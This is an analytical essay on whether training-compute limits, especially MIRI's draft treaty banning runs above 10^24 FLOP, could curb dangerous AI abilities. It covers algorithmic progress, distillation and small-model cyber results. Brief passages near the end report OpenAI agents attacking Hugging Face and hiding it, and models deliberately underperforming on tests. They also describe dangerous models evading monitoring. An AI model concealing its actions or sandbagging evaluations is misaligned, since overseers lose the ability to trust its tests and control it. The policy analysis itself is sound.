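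The biology copy improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It beat the expert baseline on long written questions but was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

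Retraining hardly improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. It never scored above o3, and neither model succeeded in simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, which are not problems specific to hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws at home might accept that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably alert the defenders.

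OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity after the retraining. The cybersecurity conclusion looks solid for mid-2025, because the model was far from completing an attack. The biology conclusion is a closer call, because OpenAI already treated ChatGPT agent as High, and the retrained copy, which roughly matches o3, may not be far behind. However, o3 was among the models that gave novices little measurable help in Active Site's laboratory trial.

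The researchers may also not have brought out everything the model could do. Their training dataset was small and included no real zero-days, and they gave the model only basic tools. They did not put back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which a determined group might try to do. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release, although SecureBio, METR and others gave feedback.

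A negative result for one model also cannot establish a minimum for D, the least training compute that can produce the ability, because another developer with the same compute and better data might have trained a more capable model. Wallace and colleagues warn that if AI keeps improving at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

For some time the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three older estimates: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a figure of about threefold a year that researchers inferred from falling prices.

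Newer estimates are mostly higher and much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects them and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes post-training, which the older figures largely left out. The post is informal and describes its data as poor. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolated to a year, that is an improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. Comparing models five years apart gives a less extreme rate. gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

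Controlled experiments give lower rates. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes training small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer methods and data cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the six years, better data contributed a factor of 12 and better model design a factor of 3.7. However, the largest run used 10^19 FLOP, and the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, two of the main ways companies have recently improved their models.

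The small runs may also miss improvements that only help in big ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older networks they replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

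If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from steady invention was a by-product of growing compute. A company that kept training small models would have seen far less progress than one at the frontier.

This does not mean that progress will be slow at 10^24 FLOP. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and a run under a ceiling of 10^24 could be a million times larger. The effect of a ceiling depends on whether the next improvements work at 10^24 or only at 10^26 and above, which can't be determined from experiments this small. Improvements in data may also behave differently from improvements in model design. The Dwarkesh Podcast experimenters suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large ones have spare capacity and can absorb worse material.

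### From 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4's level. Moving it down to 10^24 means cutting the requirement 500-fold. If methods improve by a factor r each year, that takes:

years = log(500) / log(r)

At threefold a year, a 500-fold fall takes log(500) / log(3) = 2.70 / 0.477 ≈ 5.7 years. The table also gives the time for a 100-fold fall, which reaches gpt-oss-120b's level.

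| Improvement each year | Down to 5 × 10^24 | Down to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (small-scale experiment) | 10.2 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3 (older standard estimate) | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 50 (high end of the interval) | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |

An ability that needed all of Grok 4's compute in July 2025 would arrive in early 2031 at the threefold rate and in early 2028 at the tenfold rate. An ability that appeared at 5 × 10^26 FLOP but needed less would arrive sooner. Both rates come from general benchmarks, and dangerous abilities may not follow them. gpt-oss-120b came close to OpenAI's o4-mini on standard tests but could not attack a simulated network, so a model can match a larger one on exam questions well before it does so on long practical tasks.

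A freeze on training compute could slow all these rates. Part of the measured progress came from scaling up existing methods, which would stop under a freeze. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could also substantially slow the discovery of new methods.

A cap on the size of single runs would leave most research computing legal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Improvements in data seem especially likely to continue, since researchers can test a new dataset by training small models on it. AI systems could take over much of this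 testing, which is one way the acceleration at Anthropic might continue under a freeze.

Based on the evidence, I would put most weight on rates between threefold and tenfold without a freeze and somewhat lower rates with one, but nobody has observed a freeze.

### Learning from a larger model

Developers have other ways to get more capability out of a given amount of training compute. The most important is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on text produced by a larger "teacher" model that took more compute to train. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI.

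The 3% figure understates the compute the ability requires, because it leaves out the compute used to train the large teacher model. Distillation also reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without making new ones possible. If no model has yet used more than 10^25 FLOP, students can approach the level of the best teacher but have no stronger model to learn from. A capable small model with a large teacher therefore does not show that small-scale training is enough by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive 8-billion-parameter model has the same weakness as evidence, because it relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies.

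If no one had ever trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, D might be much higher than the small models of 2026 suggest. But a ceiling on training compute adopted now would leave the large models in existence, and developers could use them as teachers.

Companies already do this on a large scale. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which Denain and Wu cite as one possible reason why MiniMax needed relatively few experiments of its own. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The extent of this reliance is hard to measure from outside. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. The same doubt applies to gpt-oss-120b, because larger models may have written some of its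 training data, which OpenAI describes only in general terms.

### More training afterwards, and more thinking time

Post-training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Epoch AI lists estimates that individual techniques produce the same gain as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Teaching models to reason at length before answering matched roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. These gains don't repeat indefinitely. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b heavily in reasoning and tool use, which is probably why further training in cybersecurity achieved so little.

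Using more compute at inference also raises capability. Users of gpt-oss-120b can choose how long it reasons, and on a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025 its score rises from 50% at the lowest setting to 93% at the highest. On a very hard exam covering many subjects, it rises from 5% to 15%. OpenAI finds that accuracy on most tasks grows with the logarithm of the length of the reasoning, so each further gain requires several times as much reasoning as the last.

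Extra computing did not improve the model's scores on biology questions when Wallace and colleagues had it answer them many times and took the most common answer. Repetition seems to help when a model sometimes gets a problem right and the success can be verified, as with a working exploit, but it helps less when the model lacks the knowledge.

### Open-weight and small models in 2026

The open models of 2026 are much stronger than gpt-oss-120b. In April CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, on nine benchmarks in five areas and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that it performed at a similar level to GPT-5, which OpenAI treats as High in biology. This raises the possibility that DeepSeek's model is also High, but does not establish it, because an average over general benchmarks is not a biology assessment.

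Chinese models have been further behind in cyberattack ability. In the joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By October the gap had narrowed. Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen so far from an open model (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

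A lag measured in months is weak evidence of how much compute a model needs. At threefold to tenfold a year, eight months of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about two to five, so a company could match GPT-5 eight months later and still need far more than 10^24 FLOP. Chinese companies have also been training larger models, so the lag may be shrinking as much because of more compute as because of better methods.

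Fast models from the leading companies raise a similar problem. OpenAI has given High ratings to GPT-5.5 Instant, which it built for quick replies. A model that answers quickly usually uses less compute per word, but it may have taken a lot of compute to train or have learned from a larger model.

Small models have also improved quickly. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, compared the scores of over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. But a smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train, because a developer can train it on more text. gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Llama-3.1-8B, yet took nearly seven times as much compute to train. Puri, a researcher at RAND, also simulated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, fraud and sexual extortion, and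 estimated that ten older data-centre chips, worth a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of them. A training ceiling would not prevent these serious crimes, but they are well short of catastrophe, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry them out.

### The dispute over AISLE's small models

In April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security software, gave much smaller models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that all eight models tested, including gpt-oss-20b, recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Results differed sharply on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, where gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix, while another open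 model declared the code sound. Fort concluded that a company's advantage lies in the system built around a model rather than in the model itself.

Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part in advance. Mythos Preview had searched whole programs, whereas the small models received the faulty code along with context about it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that these hints make the two achievements incomparable. In a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, a critic cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep in which even frontier models missed the flaws without hints. The critic also notes that AISLE's follow-up work recovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw. In a separate replication by the company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 found it in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

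False alarms are a further problem. After a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE tested six models on both versions, three times each. Every model caught the real flaw every time, but only gpt-oss-120b also recognised the repaired code every time. A model that calls everything dangerous will always catch the real flaw, but using it to search a large program would produce thousands of false reports for a person or another model to check.

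Fort accepts that the tests do not show small models finding and exploiting such flaws unaided. The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggested, because it is mostly about finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting them. AISLE also benefits commercially if the choice of model matters little, because its product can use any model, and Anthropic benefits if its own model looks exceptional.

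AISLE's results are still useful evidence about compute, because they compare two models from the same developer and the same month. gpt-oss-120b, trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, understood the OpenBSD flaw and could tell broken code from repaired code. gpt-oss-20b failed at both after training with about a tenth as much compute. The comparison uses only a handful of attempts, and the smaller model did better on a third, much easier exercise. But it suggests that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have excluded some real skill at analysing flaws in 2025, and that a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed it.

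## A proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), published by MIRI, presents a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP worldwide. That limit is a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Under it, OpenAI could not have trained gpt-oss-120b, which it released three months before MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. But because the limit is so far below the frontier, the draft is a good test of how much a cut in training compute could prevent.

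### What the draft allows and forbids

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and make up its governing council, at least at first. A technical body would run inspections and keep the rules up to date.

| Training run (FLOP) | Rule | Models of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Qwen1.5-0.5B |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors approve and monitor the run | Evo 1, gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B |
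| Above 10^24 | Banned | Evo 2, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 |

Runs in the middle group would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

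To enforce the limits, countries would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed, or five years at the 40% of full speed that large runs often reach. The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions or, as a last resort, targeted military action.

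People could keep using any model that existed when the agreement took effect, and could retrain it with up to 10^23 FLOP.

### Why the line is so low

One of MIRI's main reasons for the ban is that "nobody knows" how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notable dangerous ability. Developers can use small training runs to forecast a larger model's prediction error but not its abilities, and even the error forecasts assume that methods and data stay the same.

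MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. But MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would deprive the world of a great deal of value. Scher and colleagues still think the risk justifies a strict limit, because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. Readers who think extinction is much less likely have less reason to accept such a limit.

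The second reason is the delay before an agreement takes effect, which MIRI assumed would be one to two years. If methods improve between threefold and tenfold a year, after two years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP using 2025 methods. The upper figure is a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, so the limit might turn out less drastic than it looks.

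MIRI also thought frontier models might already be close to some dangerous abilities. It cited the companies' precautionary statements about biological and chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence that models were speeding up AI development. But it held that the models of 2025 were not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense".

A higher limit would make inspection easier, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes around 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, whereas a run of 10^24 takes around 1,000 and costs about a million dollars. MIRI gave this less weight. It describes the limit of 10^24 FLOP as its current best guess, and as a gamble that this is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

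### Abilities that already exist

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below the current maximum. Their draft would not require any models to be scrapped. By their count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using the many of these with public parameters.

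The exemption preserves every dangerous ability that models have when the agreement starts. OpenAI could keep running GPT-6 Astra, and anyone could keep running the open-weight GLM-5.3, which has completed simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The draft also does not limit inference compute, so users could let these models work for longer, as OpenAI's experts did when Astra spent 41 hours on a browser exploit.

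The ban could still prevent other developers from training new models with the same abilities. In 2025, 10^24 FLOP was probably too little to train a model that could write exploits. Training gpt-oss-120b took five times as much compute, and the model could not attack a simulated network even after OpenAI retrained it. Limiting the number of models with these abilities would help, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can at least supervise its users.

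The limit on retraining would constrain large models more than small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is only 0.02% of the original training compute for a model the size of Grok 4, which would rule out the heaviest post-training but not a modest adjustment. For Evo 2 it is more than 4%, which would leave plenty of room to retrain the model, although inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP.

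The draft would restrict new biological design models much more than a freeze would, but it lists medical technology as a possible exception and encourages drug discovery research. Inspectors would have to decide whether a model that designs proteins or genomes is a medical tool or a hazard, even though it could be both.

### The authors' likely reply

Scher and colleagues would probably answer first that these abilities are not their target. They accept that cyberattacks and new biological weapons could cause unprecedented catastrophes, but write that "humanity can probably survive them". They think a superintelligence beyond human control could kill everyone. Leaving existing models in use preserves the models' benefits and makes the agreement easier to accept. This position is consistent, but it means the draft deliberately leaves some risk of catastrophe in place.

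Supporters of the ban would also say that the research limits are meant to keep the compute limit from weakening. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods, so restricting only one would let it keep improving through the other. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink by two-thirds each year, until home computers could train dangerous AI. A sudden advance could be worse, because it might come without warning. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

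Countries would check on research through interviews, informants and auditors inside organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The 5,000 figure is rough because it starts from the contributors that six developers list for their models and then allows for companies that do not publish such lists.

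Their third answer is that the compute limits can change. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the technical body could test new models to update the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval, and either the United States or China could veto it. A lower limit would apply only to future training.

These answers deal with the erosion of the limit better than with existing models. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can cause catastrophic harm when someone runs it, or can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control its use as well as its training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence in this way. Since then, OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and METR has estimated that Anthropic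 is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. By their reasoning, an agreement signed now might have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be far more intrusive.

### Compared with a freeze

A freeze at today's estimated frontier would set the ceiling at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 5,000 times the draft's limit. Developers could keep training models as capable as today's best, whereas under the draft's limit they would have to wait for better methods. An ability that now takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train would take only 10^24 FLOP after about 3.7 years if methods became ten times more efficient each year, or 7.8 years if they became three times more efficient. Effective limits on research would make the wait longer.

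If the freeze came from a halt in the supply of chips, the ceiling would be less exact. Companies could exceed the old record by running their chips for longer or by pooling them. The ceiling would later fall, because AI chips typically last only a few years. Unlike a limit on training, a shortage would also reduce the number of copies of a model that people could run. But it would not remove any existing capabilities, and companies would probably save their remaining chips for the most valuable uses, which might include automated AI research.

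### Compute as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), like the Frontier Model Forum, recommends that regulators use compute as a first filter, not as grounds for a ban. Closer testing would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that a developer can drop them after showing they are unnecessary.

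They also argue that stricter requirements generally call for a higher threshold, so that fewer developers have to meet them. MIRI's draft instead applies the strictest requirement, a ban, at a very low level of compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler considered it very cautious even to monitor models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if a registration rule covers a harmless model by accident, the company only has to do some extra paperwork. A ban would instead prevent anyone from using the model. MIRI accepts that loss because it is comparing it with extinction.

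A compute threshold also reduces the number of models that need testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without one, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. It suggested in 2024 that governments could test models above a threshold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. But a result like OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-5 in biology would not clearly justify either raising the threshold or banning the model.

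If a compute threshold stays fixed, more and more models will exceed it and need checking. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, so there would be no new models above that limit to test, but its inspectors would have to supervise every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

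MIRI objects to relying on tests mainly because the results may come too late. Heim and Koessler agree that nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, and they list this among their reasons for using compute. They and MIRI disagree over whether a developer can contain a dangerous model after training it. OpenAI's handling of Astra somewhat supports the filter approach, since the company recognised the danger before release and restricted the model. That would not have been enough if someone had stolen the model first. It also does little about other developers, who may soon release a similar open-weight model.

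### Hooker's case against fixed lines

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that a fixed threshold works even as a filter. She calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In her view, the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She adds that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

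Hooker cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, warns that models well below a threshold may be more capable than those above it and still get less oversight.

These examples are weaker than they look because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Heim and Koessler also reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds, which can be useful as filters without being exact. That defence does not help MIRI, because nobody tests the models that a ban rules out, and a dangerous model below the limit could pass unless inspectors noticed it. MIRI answers that compute is a better guide to ability when limits on research keep methods from improving.

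Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, together with an index of several risk measures. Such a threshold would keep a filter focused on the leading models, but it could not work as a ceiling because it would rise with the models it was meant to limit.

She also warns that developers could exploit vague rules for counting FLOP. The draft agreement closes one such loophole by counting low-precision training operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total.

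### How a training limit loses force

Supporters of a ban worry about erosion as well. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at MIRI and is one of the main authors of the draft agreement. He argues that a limit on training works only while advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and while models trained below the limit are harmless. He describes four ways in which this could change:

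- Developers could learn to spread a single training run across many small clusters, each of which is legal by itself.
- Better methods could bring dangerous abilities below the limit. Barnett cites estimates of progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top rate, an ability that takes all of today's frontier compute would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years.
- People could get dangerous abilities out of a permitted model by running it for longer.
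- Research limits could fail, because researchers might move to countries that refuse inspections, governments might run secret programmes, or AI systems might do the research themselves.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says that extra inference compute could make a model trained below a compute threshold as capable as models trained above it, and calls this a big challenge for such thresholds. But it expects the gains to level off until researchers find ways to use more compute. A model at GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it.

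A dangerous model would be much harder to control after training. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that deleted such a model could not reliably prove to a rival that no copy remained. Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, and the draft agreement allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside its monitored facilities.

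In August 2026 Barnett still thought that existing models were safe enough to leave in use. His definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help develop a more harmful successor. METR's later assessment of Anthropic makes it less clear that the best models fall outside that definition.

Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor how companies use their chips. He wants them to act early because there may be no visible sign of a point of no return, so they cannot be sure that they have not already passed it.

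### Limits defined by ability

A law could also ban a dangerous ability directly, however much compute it took. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill of this kind in September 2026, but it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

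The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The agency would monitor leading models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, and Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that it would criminalise today's AI.

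Rules like these could apply to small models and existing ones, which MIRI's draft mostly does not restrict. Better methods would not weaken the rules, since they would prohibit an ability regardless of how much compute it takes. But much depends on the wording, as Anthropic showed when it redefined CB-2. A rule covering models that can do "a broad range" of tasks could apply to many current models or none.

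Developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. Sanders's announcement mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) attributes that attack to over a thousand OpenAI agents and says they also tried to hide what they were doing. A ban on models that carry out unauthorised cyberattacks would have applied to those agents only after OpenAI had built them.

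Tests can also miss an ability. Heim and Koessler note that proving a model lacks an ability is difficult, and that a company might deliberately make its model do badly on a test, or a deceptive model might deliberately do badly itself. The bill's phrase "easily be modified" makes testing harder, because testers would have to judge what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI tried to judge this by retraining gpt-oss-120b before release, but most companies have not published anything comparable.

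Developers may not be able to remove one ability from a model without harming others. Removing its skill at hacking, for example, might also make it worse at ordinary programming. Nobody can verify that every copy of a model has been destroyed, as Barnett notes.

MIRI would also prefer to limit abilities directly, but its draft limits compute because inspectors can check it in advance. The draft does include a limited test of ability. During a permitted run, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the training if the copies showed worrying abilities. Testing these copies could reveal a danger earlier than testing the finished model would.
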